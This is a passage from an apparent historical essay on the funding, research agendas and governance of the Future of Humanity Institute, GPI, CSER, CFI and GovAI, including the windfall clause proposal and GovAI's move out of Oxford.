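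So GPI seems to have introduced established economists to its questions more than it trained its own staff to publish at that level. This was still useful, because Charles Jones, an affiliate, published a paper on the trade-off between economic growth and existential risk from AI in *American Economic Review: Insights*, which showed that at least one leading journal would publish work on a subject very close to FHI's. Leopold Aschenbrenner began a related paper on growth and existential risk as an intern at FHI and wrote it with Philip Trammell, but it remained a working paper.

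GPI took up psychology last, which left the least time for that research to be published. Of the nineteen psychology papers listed on GPI's closing page, only five had appeared in journals by the time it closed in July 2025, and many of the others dated from that year.

### Ties to effective altruism

GPI's founders gave sceptics a good argument in 2017: an institute that aims to win acceptance for effective altruism's core tenets has apparently decided in advance that they are true. Greaves and MacAskill also complained that most academic writing on effective altruism was "external critique", and they wanted more work from people who took its project seriously. Removing effective altruism from the mission statement did not change who worked at GPI or who funded it. Employing Thorstad is better evidence of open-mindedness, because the institute had to give something up to do so.

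Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a narrow set of values dominated research on existential risk also applies to GPI, since strong longtermism was one of the three beliefs they objected to. Greaves and MacAskill had a partial answer. They used total utilitarianism to simplify the calculations, but argued that their conclusion holds under many other moral views, because even someone who sees no loss in people never being born should want to prevent a future full of miserable lives.

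Masrani, a critic outside the institute, accused Greaves and MacAskill of telling people, in the 2019 version of their paper, simply to ignore what happens in the next hundred or even thousand years. This was an understandable exaggeration. In 2021 they stressed that they were making a comparison, that the benefits people can achieve in the near future are not small, and that their case did not require doing net harm now. They still held that, in the most important decisions, people can find the best options by first considering only the far future.

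Most of these arguments took place online, where GPI's staff were not especially seeking debate. When a reader asked under *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* where to post an objection to one of the institute's papers, they were told that any medium would do, but that academic publications were particularly welcome. This was a generous invitation to philosophers, but anyone else would have needed to learn the literature first and then wait a year or two for peer review.

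## Who paid for the centres and on what terms

GPI could wait years for journals to accept its papers partly because Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, kept paying its staff. Open Philanthropy awarded GPI six grants worth about $17.6 million between 2018 and 2023, and it also became the main funder of FHI and of GovAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made all the grants discussed here before changing its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

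The two Cambridge centres relied mostly on other donors, who usually paid for a stated project or post.

| Centre | Funder | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Start-up grant and extensions |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Programme on future technology |
| FHI | Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
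| FHI | Private donors | £760,000, plus £225,000 | Before 2016 | The £225,000 supplemented the technology programme |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support, mostly for reserves |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4m | Three years from 2018 | Named programmes, partly dependent on hiring |
| CSER | Jaan Tallinn | £60,000 | 2013 | Seed funding |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2.7m | 2015–2018 | One research project |
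| CSER | Future of Life Institute | $1m | Five years from 2023 | Director's post |
| CSER | Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar" | Permanent | Endowed professorship |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Ten years | One centre, chosen by competition |
| CFI | Stiftung Mercator | €1.9m | Five years | Joint project with Bonn |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy | $17.6m | Six grants, 2018–2023 | General support and running costs |
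| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | At least $15.8m | 2020 to June 2025 | Mostly general support |

### FHI's first decade

FHI received £1.3 million from James Martin's school between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year, roughly the cost of three researchers. According to Sandberg, FHI won a second round of funding from the school in 2011, worth £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The stated subject of this grant was long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, which was broad enough to cover almost anything FHI wanted to study.

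Amlin's £0.9 million paid for research on a much narrower question, whether the insurance industry's reliance on a few shared models might cause a crisis like that of 2007–8. Insurers use these imperfect mathematical models to estimate their losses from catastrophes. If one of the models is wrong, many companies may underprice cover for the same disaster, and a single storm could then ruin several of them. By 2015 the collaboration had produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

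Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. This closely matches his figures of £2.5 million from the school, £0.9 million from Amlin and £760,000 from individuals, which are 60, 22 and 18 per cent of the £4.16 million total. If the £225,000 that a private donor added to the technology programme is a separate gift, the total is about £4.4 million and the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent.

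But the split leaves out all of FHI's other grants, including the European Union's money for ENHANCE, the early study of human enhancement, and two large awards from 2015: €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute. Those two awards were worth about £2.6 million at the time, or about 60 per cent of the total on Sandberg's list, although FHI would have spent much of the money after 2016. The 60/20/20 split therefore understates how much FHI depended on project grants.

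Project grants drew staff away from the questions FHI had chosen, because someone had to do the promised work and a group of four had hardly anyone to spare. Sandberg quotes an online comment from someone at FHI, who said that a shortage of private money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant research, which could in turn discourage private donors. The comment was partly a plea for donations, so it may overstate the problem, but it fits Sandberg's own concession about the early papers.

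### What Open Philanthropy paid FHI to do

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 in general support for FHI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its unrestricted reserves, which then stood at about £327,000. It was spending around £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived irregularly. With a year's spending in reserve, it could offer someone a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded, and keep researchers on between grants.

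Sandberg puts Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI at £13.3 million, and the funder later raised the maximum by £100,000. Spread over three years, the award offered FHI roughly as much each year as the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in its whole first decade, by Sandberg's list. It was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but much of it went unspent because the faculty limited and then froze hiring.

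Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's funding "generous and unrestricted". It was certainly generous, but Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes the 2018 award as a package for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (FHI's word for the study of what most affects humanity's long-term prospects). The largest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million, perhaps 70 per cent of the maximum, and the rest depended on successful hiring.

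Later grants were even more restricted. Two grants made in 2020, together worth £1.3 million, could be spent only on new research scholars. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4 million, and labels only the 2017 grant, a tenth of the total, as general support.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy also worried that FHI's junior researchers got too little guidance, that much of its best work came from Bostrom alone, and that it had limited policy experience and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. FHI's staff reviewed this assessment before publication, so it was probably no harsher than they could accept. A year later, the largest parts of Open Philanthropy's new award went to training, biosecurity and governance, which were close to the weaknesses it had listed. Open Philanthropy was probably steering FHI, and FHI probably agreed with the assessment,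 since it was applying for £13 million and had good reason to agree.

### From Tallinn's gift to an endowed chair at CSER

CSER's first donors mainly funded its search for larger donors. It received £60,000 from Tallinn, then gifts from Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who managed a New York fund for start-up companies. CSER expected to use their money for workshops, lectures, media work and writing grant applications. CSER and FHI's joint bid for European Research Council funding failed in the final round, and the larger donors CSER then found were private foundations.

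The Templeton World Charity Foundation, set up by the investor John Templeton, gave CSER $2,744,668 for three years from October 2015, about thirty times Tallinn's first gift. The work was unusually open for a project grant. According to the foundation's page for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, CSER was to draft a model of what managing such risk would require, try out parts of it and learn from the failures.

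The Templeton World Charity Foundation treated that project as a pilot and paid for a second one under Rees. According to the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the second project ran from December 2019 to November 2022, and its promised results included academic papers, policy reports and two books. It started fourteen months after the first was due to finish, so CSER must have covered the gap with other money or by stretching the old grant. FHI had wanted reserves for this kind of problem.

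Research grants also do not necessarily pay for a director. The Future of Life Institute gave CSER $1 million, which paid for a full five-year post for its next director, the historian Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023. The institute's grant notice, *University of Cambridge* (2023), states that CSER could not otherwise have recruited a director of his calibre. Connelly left before the five years were over.

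Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and a friend of Rees, has since endowed a chair at CSER, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the gift as a "multi-million-dollar endowment" but doesn't give the figure. A university normally invests an endowment and pays the professor from the returns, so the post does not end when a grant runs out. Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER a permanent part of Cambridge. Feinberg talked about AI, but also about floods and solar flares that could cut off a region's electricity. These concerns suit CSER's broad agenda better than they would have suited FHI's.

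### The Leverhulme competition and what comes after it

Bostrom needed the support of one wealthy man to start FHI, but CFI's founders had to win two competitions, one within Cambridge and one run by the Leverhulme Trust. On 10 December 2014 the trust announced that it would pay up to £10 million over ten years for each of several new research centres. Each university could lead only one bid, so the CFI proposal had to be chosen as Cambridge's entry before the trust would read it. In Fundermental's blog post *Picking Winners* (2015), someone who had to organise this selection at one university complained of scant guidelines and "lots and lots of emails".

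Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* reports that the trust then chose four centres across the country. One was CFI, and another was for forensic science. Price and his colleagues had to interest judges who had no special reason to care about superintelligence, and the breadth of their bid may have helped. A later call, C2D3's *Restricted Call*, told applicants that the trust expected the social sciences and humanities to be an integral part of any centre. If the trust had similar preferences in 2015, CFI's mixture of philosophers, engineers and literary scholars made sense for winning the grant as well as for the research.

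CFI received about £1 million a year, compared with the more than £4 million a year that Open Philanthropy offered FHI in 2018, but its grant ran for more than three times as long. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the grant to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities. He thought its length was one of its most important features because talented people could now expect lasting careers in the field.

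The headline sum also leaves out what the university must contribute. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing*, written for a later round, says that the trust pays to cover only part of a director's teaching, and only for three years. The university must supply the rest of the director's time for the life of the centre, and all of the ordinary co-investigators' time. A centre on these terms therefore needs a university willing to subsidise it, whereas FHI's donors paid for people who had no teaching duties.

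Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped in 2015 to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant. CFI's first ten years ended in October 2026, and no replacement of similar size seems to have followed. Smaller grants have paid for particular projects. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator gave Cambridge €1.9 million for research with the University of Bonn on how to keep AI from entrenching discrimination. The University of Bonn's *What does artificial intelligence do to us* puts the full joint budget at €3.8 million over five years. This money pays for design principles and training for developers, and Cambridge cannot simply use it to cover the salaries of people who study animal intelligence.

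CFI might have trouble going back to Leverhulme for the same work, since under the later round's rules applicants should not duplicate existing centres of comparable size. The University of Cambridge's appeal for support, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invites gifts from philanthropists and from companies that want AI to be a force for good. Company money could keep the centre going, but it would also make some readers wonder how freely the centre could criticise those companies.

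### Renewals for GPI and GovAI

GPI's first grant from Open Philanthropy, in February 2018, was worth £2,410,953 over five years. Open Philanthropy expected the institute to hire three early-career research fellows without tenure and two operations staff, rent a larger office, and pay for visitors and seminars. It made five more awards by October 2023, including one for four years and another for two. The awards overlapped, which gave GPI some protection if a renewal failed.

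The funder's reasons for supporting GPI changed more than GPI did. It classed the 2018 grant as support for effective altruism, the 2021 grant as support for research on humanity's long-run future, and the 2022 and 2023 grants as work on global catastrophic risks. The last two grants, worth $5.6 million, were for operating costs. One of them and part of the other went to GPI through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university.

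GovAI also received money through more than one route. While still part of FHI, it received $450,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers, to bring in three visiting researchers. After becoming independent, it received $2.5 million to $3 million at a time, with few conditions. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants up to February 2025 totalling $13 million, about three-quarters of it labelled general support. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million for research and training people who want to enter the field.

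GovAI's other donors gave much less. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $756,000 from Tallinn, all but $60,000 of it matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

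### Did the Oxford model need unrestricted money?

Sandberg says that Open Philanthropy's money left FHI free to expand in whatever way its members thought would do most good. Considerable evidence supports this. Members complained about chasing grants when the institute was short of money, and it grew to about 40 people once it was well funded. Reserves also made it less risky to hire someone whose interests did not match an existing grant.

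The dates don't fit this explanation well, though. FHI's founding papers on existential risk, its 2008 conference and *Superintelligence* all came before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Bostrom wrote the book while FHI was funded by the Martin School, a few individuals and whatever else it could win. The Martin School's grants probably gave him enough freedom, because they lasted for years and their subjects were hard to define narrowly. They were also small. When FHI was at its largest, most of its money came with the condition that it be spent on particular programmes chosen by the funder.

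Those programmes were FHI's own, so the earmarks restricted researchers only when they wanted to change subjects, which FHI's members were supposed to do often. Under the 2018 terms, someone who wanted to drop biosecurity for a new subject would have had to persuade the funder or describe the new subject as macrostrategy. GPI and GovAI had looser terms than FHI in this respect, although GPI kept to a much more settled agenda. The claim is therefore right about the need for patient donors with broad interests, but it overstates the importance of Open Philanthropy's later money.

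### Donors who thought alike

The three organisations that began in Oxford received at least $54 million from Open Philanthropy, and a few people close to the recipients decided on the grants. Nick Beckstead, a former FHI research fellow, investigated FHI's 2017 and 2018 grants and GPI's first grant for Open Philanthropy. In 2017 he listed "values aligned with effective altruism" among the strengths of FHI's researchers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of the grants to FHI, GPI and GovAI. Tallinn gave money to FHI, CSER and GovAI, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funded FHI and CSER.

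This could narrow research without anyone acting in bad faith. A researcher can normally take an unpopular idea to a second funder if the first turns it down, but if the same few people decide for several institutes, they make the same mistakes for all of them. Researchers may also guess what donors want and never propose anything else. Cremer and Kemp's account of colleagues who feared that criticism would offend funders is the most direct evidence of this, though it comes from one side of a dispute.

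However, FHI had usually chosen its subjects before donors funded them. It held its first AI conference in 2011, and Open Philanthropy began funding it later because it already liked the work. The best example of a donor changing what FHI did is biosecurity, which the donor added to the institute's work without displacing other subjects. Open Philanthropy thought FHI lacked expertise in pandemics and paid it to hire a specialist, Piers Millett. But pandemics were also one of Open Philanthropy's own priorities, so this does not show that it would have paid for a subject it thought unimportant. Its support for GPI while Thorstad was criticising longtermism there is better evidence that it tolerated disagreement.

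Other funders narrowed research too. The European Union wanted studies of human enhancement, and Amlin wanted research on insurance models. A centre that needs approval from referees in several disciplines may also drop its oddest questions before it applies. CSER and CFI had more varied donors and a wider agenda, but their founders had chosen much of that agenda before the large grants arrived. With only five centres to compare, it is hard to tell whether varied donors broadened the research or broad research attracted more kinds of donor.

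The dependence itself is beyond dispute, and I would put more weight on it than on any narrowing that has been shown so far.

A centre is under pressure to please its main donor, even an open-minded one, if that donor decides every year or two whether to continue. Leverhulme's ten-year grant freed CFI from this pressure for most of a decade. Feinberg's endowment permanently frees one professor from it, but CSER still has to raise the money for almost everyone else. CSER's current director, S.M. Amadae, has called the gift a "springboard" and hopes that other donors will match it.

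## How the AI governance programme grew inside the institute and left the university

GovAI has developed outside any university, while CSER is seeking funding to become a permanent part of Cambridge. Of the later centres, GovAI came most directly out of FHI and has moved furthest from the Oxford model.

### From Yale to Oxford

The political scientist Allan Dafoe started the AI governance work at Yale University, where he was an assistant professor studying war and peace. In 2016 he set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group there. By then he was also a research associate at FHI and was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" in Oxford. He joined FHI in 2017 to establish its Governance of AI Program, and the Centre for the Governance of AI succeeded the programme in 2018.

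Sources date GovAI's founding to 2016, 2017 or 2018. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's 2021 announcement that it was leaving Oxford, gives 2018, and a footnote mentions the 2017 programme and the 2016 Yale group. Sandberg dates it to 2017, when the work came to FHI. Since leaving Oxford, GovAI has preferred 2016. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that the organisation is ten years old.

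GovAI's two founding dates are easy to reconcile, but they suggest different histories. If it began in 2017, it was created at FHI. If it began in 2016, it started at Yale and spent four years at Oxford before leaving. The second account is accurate about Dafoe but slightly understates FHI's part, since he already had ties to Oxford when he ran the Yale group.

### What FHI supplied and what Dafoe's group added

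Sandberg writes that in 2017 the field acquired "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". Dafoe had brought at least part of the plan with him. He gave a talk at Stanford University while still at Yale, and according to CISAC's notice for it, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he already divided the research into questions about the technology, AI politics and AI governance. In that talk "AI governance" meant only the third part, the options for managing AI globally, but by 2018 he was using the term for the whole field.

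When Dafoe came to FHI, his programme gained colleagues who had already thought about the politics of AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled rival teams that could move faster by skimping on safety, and showed that a winner-takes-all contest may push them to do so. In its 2020 annual report, the last from inside Oxford, GovAI thanked FHI for "good ideas, brilliant people, and a truly long-term perspective", and mentioned growing links with the university's departments of politics and computer science. It then had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators.

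The programme added political science methods to FHI's work. FHI had mostly reasoned about what very capable machines might do, while Dafoe's group also collected evidence about what governments, companies and voters do. It surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI, and later 524 machine learning researchers. Jeffrey Ding studied China's AI capabilities and found that several common beliefs about its competition with the United States were wrong. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years 1944 to 1951, when governments discussed international control of nuclear weapons. According to GovAI's summary, they found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be weak and cynical.

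Much of this work was suitable for ordinary political science journals, and some of it appeared in them, so the group had less trouble than most of FHI in explaining its work to an established discipline. The group also brought some disagreement into the institute. In a 2020 podcast, Garfinkel, then a researcher in the group, argued that the classic case for catastrophic AI accidents, which FHI had done more than almost anyone to make well known, often relied on vague abstractions such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He still thought that work on AI safety and governance was very valuable.

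### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) defined the new field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". While AI safety research deals with how engineers build a system, AI governance deals with the institutions around them. It tries to make it more likely that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, time, training and support to do so for everyone's benefit.

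Dafoe illustrated the problem with a scenario in which a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research itself in 6 to 24 months. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The laboratory and its government need advice on what to do, and so do rivals who may soon hear about it. Dafoe wanted researchers to prepare that advice in advance.

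The agenda divides the research into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving, and how difficult it is to make safe. The second, AI politics, covers the interests of companies, states and publics, and problems such as unemployment, surveillance and arms races. The third, AI ideal governance, covers what arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate, and which values those arrangements should serve.

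Dafoe named four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Leaders could use lie detection, automated weapons and constant monitoring to build a totalitarian state that nobody can overthrow.
- A great power could start a war because AI gave it a first-strike advantage or threatened to give one to its rival, or a crisis could escalate faster than people could manage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, which is more likely if they are racing.
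- Competition could slowly wear away whatever people care about, because anyone who puts other values ahead of power and wealth falls behind those who don't.

Only the third of these is the central danger in *Superintelligence*. The first two could happen even if engineers had solved every technical safety problem, which is a good argument for a separate field. The fourth is harder to study because it involves no sudden disaster and resembles ordinary economic life.

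Economists would call all four risks externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. Dafoe thought good institutions were close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. They are plausibly necessary, because a company can't end a race by itself, but calling them sufficient seems too strong unless one assumes that safety researchers will succeed given enough time.

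He warned that the agenda covered topics beyond his expertise, and said he focused on extreme risks partly because he was writing for people who prioritised them, such as effective altruists. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within a decade, and about 25 per cent within two decades, but added that such forecasts were not especially reliable. He gave newcomers an overview of the problems and deliberately did not tell them which to choose.

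### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, one of the programme's early proposals, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) asked what should happen if a few companies made enormous profits from AI while many people lost their jobs. They proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any such profits. The promise would apply only to profits so large that no company could earn them without a fundamental breakthrough in AI.

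The group suggested a scale like an income tax's, measured against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In its example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing | $268 billion | $0 |
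| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Because the bands depend on the size of the world economy, inflation and ordinary growth would not trigger the clause. The company would keep at least half of every extra dollar, so it would always have a reason to earn more.

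To judge whether any company would sign, O'Keefe and his co-authors estimated what the promise would cost. They supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same amount every year for ever. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60 per cent more than the $414 million in cash given in 2015 by the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor that year. The estimate is quite sensitive to the discount rate. At exactly 10 per cent the expected cost is nearly $1 billion, so the group seems to have used a rate closer to 11 per cent.

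The low probability also matters for the legal argument. American managers must act in their company's interest, but courts generally let them make charitable gifts. Courts also judge a decision by what managers knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. Paying the head of a $100 million company that much would have been absurd, but the options were a reasonable reward in 2005 because nobody knew what they would be worth.

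By this reasoning, the clause is cheap and clearly legal only while a windfall is unlikely. A company with a 10 per cent chance of a windfall would face ten times the expected cost of one with a 1 per cent chance, so the companies with the best prospects, whose signatures matter most, are the hardest to persuade. The group knew this in general terms and wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall.

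The group answers two objections in the paper. One is that governments should simply tax the profits. The group agrees that taxation may be better overall, but notes that the clause needs only the consent of individual companies and could send money abroad, which few taxes do. The other is that companies will find ways to avoid paying. Careful drafting would help with loopholes and creative accounting, but the group admits that the clause probably could not stop a company determined to break its commitment. That is a serious weakness, because a company that earned almost 2 per cent of the world's income could afford a very long legal fight.

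The clause had some influence that did not depend on companies adopting it. GovAI says the clause inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way of sharing AI profits when taxes may not reach a company's monopoly gains.

By the end of 2020, three of the paper's six authors had moved to other organisations: Cullen O'Keefe to OpenAI, Peter Cihon to the software company GitHub and Carrick Flynn to a research centre in Washington. All three remained GovAI affiliates. Through moves like these, most of the programme's members came to be outside Oxford while it was still legally part of the university.

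### Two accounts of the departure

In 2021 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. GovAI explained that the university would not let him hold both posts and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his appointment, so it decided to become an independent nonprofit. It said its members had already been considering a nonprofit to support the field, because one would be much easier to administer and could expand into new activities. Most of its community worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

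Sandberg does not mention DeepMind. He writes that the programme left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration.

GovAI's account of the event that forced a decision fits fairly well with Sandberg's account of the conditions that made leaving attractive. GovAI's hope for lighter administration is a milder version of his complaint. In his note for the 2021 annual report, Garfinkel wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design. The faculty had frozen hiring and fundraising at FHI the year before, so Sandberg's explanation has good support, even though GovAI never put it so bluntly.

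Both accounts also suited the people who gave them. When GovAI made its announcement, several FHI researchers were waiting for the university's permission to work with the new organisation, so insulting the faculty would have been unwise. Sandberg wrote his account three years later, when the faculty had closed FHI and criticising the faculty could no longer harm the institute.

They differ more on who was at fault. If the faculty's rules drove out a successful team, Oxford lost it through bad administration. But refusing the double appointment was arguably reasonable, because a university should be careful about letting a company's senior employee run a research centre that studies how governments should control such companies.

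GovAI did not explain why another Oxford academic could not have taken over as director. Perhaps nobody suitable had a permanent enough post. If so, this was a drawback of the short contracts FHI preferred. Given where its members worked and how hard it was to hire, the group might well have left within a few years anyway, so the offer from DeepMind probably affected when it left more than whether it did.

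### From one host to another

When GovAI left Oxford, it was at first fiscally sponsored by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which later documents call Effective Ventures. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity lends a project its legal status and handles its money and administration. While the arrangement lasted, GovAI was not fully independent, because the sponsor's trustees had legal authority over it. GovAI promised to follow its advisory board's recommendations, but they were not binding.

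For about three years, GovAI had a new host that shared its aims and was used to supporting projects like it, whereas a philosophy faculty has many other responsibilities. GovAI stayed in the city of Oxford.

GovAI completed its separation in 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it set up an American charity with a British subsidiary company and replaced its advisory board with a formal board of directors. Its operations team more than doubled, partly to take over work from its sponsor. GovAI therefore calls 2025, four years after it left the university, its "first full year as an independent organization".

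After five years in the group, Garfinkel had become acting director in 2021 and later director. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. Toby Ord, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner moved from the advisory board to the new board, where Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to run FHI and then set up CSER, so by 2025 he had been involved in three of the bodies that grew out of FHI or alongside it.

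### A co-leader at DeepMind

In the original announcement, Dafoe was to stay on as co-leader. A reader objected in the comments under GovAI's post that a DeepMind employee who helped to lead GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulation. The reader argued that many forms of AI regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, and that GovAI's research agenda included the questions of when states should take control of AI companies and with what legal tools. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but the rest of the objection does not depend on that claim.

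GovAI replied that it would go on studying regulation. It planned a board on which no single group from industry, policy or academia would hold a majority. If it ever ranked AI companies by how responsible they were, for example, anyone with a clear conflict of interest would take no part in the decision. It also pointed out that its policy research had seldom praised particular companies or judged whether there should be more or less regulation.

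This last point is a poor defence, because the reader was worried about what GovAI might leave out, and an organisation that seldom judges companies could be leaving out the work that would annoy them.

GovAI later published rules on conflicts of interest. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from the decision, and those with strong conflicts must not offer opinions that might sway it. Garfinkel has the final say on most matters. GovAI publicly acknowledged that Dafoe's two roles needed care. It said it did not accept donations from for-profit organisations at the time and would refuse any gift that might compromise its independence or accuracy.

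Such rules work well for single decisions, such as whether to publish a critical paper, but less well for the slow choice of which subjects to study, where influence is hard to notice. The word "currently" also leaves room for company money in future, and the same reader had argued that this possibility alone could affect an organisation's behaviour now. GovAI also limited what it disclosed about donors. When someone asked about a funder named in the 2021 annual report, GovAI removed the name because the donor wished to remain anonymous, and said only that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

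Dafoe's role gradually shrank. By the end of 2021 he was president rather than co-leader. He then chaired the advisory board, and left in 2024 when the formal board took over. His withdrawal did more to answer the objection than the rules did, although it took three years.

GovAI had links with DeepMind besides his job there. In 2020 he and several DeepMind researchers wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on how machines could help people and each other to cooperate. Former GovAI fellows have also gone to work at DeepMind. Even so, some of GovAI's later research is uncomfortable for AI companies. In 2024 it published a rubric for grading their safety policies, though publishing a rubric is less risky than grading the companies. The next year its researchers criticised policies that let a company relax its precautions because a competitor had released a risky model, and another of its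 researchers argued that governments should supervise the leading developers. This work counts against the idea that GovAI avoids criticising the industry, though GovAI may still avoid some subjects.

### Growth after Oxford

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It wanted to recruit from a larger pool and to be nearer to policymakers and other civil society groups. By the end of that year it had as many full-time staff as FHI had at its peak.

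| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | 30 | 40 |
| Research team at the end of the year | 11 | 17 |
| Applications for three-month fellowships | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Fellows | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |

GovAI's 2025 report puts the number of fellows at 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and at 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure matches the stated increase of 125 per cent over 2024, so it is probably right if GovAI counted fellows the same way in both years. Two of the cohorts worked in London and one, for the first time, in Washington. Fellows carry out a supervised project and attend seminars. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That is a good result, but GovAI had well over a hundred applicants for each place in 2025, so it could choose people who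 might have found such jobs without its help.

In 2025 GovAI advised companies mainly on safety frameworks, in which a developer states what level of risk would be unacceptable and how it will stay below that level. GovAI's researchers commented on drafts and published their own work. Markus Anderljung, who directs its research, was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models. GovAI also lent staff to a British ministry and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

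A 2025 study by GovAI's Luca Righetti has something of FHI's old style. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not tell a government how much to worry. Righetti imagined that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which he equated with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

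$$\frac{12{,}000}{0.01 - 0.0015} \approx 1.4\text{ million}$$

Six specialists and five experienced forecasters gave similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty. Righetti was reasoning about a small chance of a very large harm, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had done with particle accelerators. He was writing for readers who had to decide soon which models were safe to release.

GovAI probably could not have done all this from a philosophy faculty that had stopped hiring. It could not easily have opened a Washington office or employed so many people from law, economics and policy. However, most of its growth came late. It had only about 20 staff at the start of 2024, and fellowship applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 a year later. By then ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject for governments and companies. This demand would have existed wherever GovAI was based, but independence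 let GovAI respond to it.

### What it gave up

At Oxford, students could write doctorates close to the group's work, as Garfinkel did, and FHI paid for some of them. GovAI is now a think tank and cannot award degrees. Its main programme lasts three months and its research scholars stay for a year, which is enough time to enter a field or change career but too short for research that needs several years in an archive.

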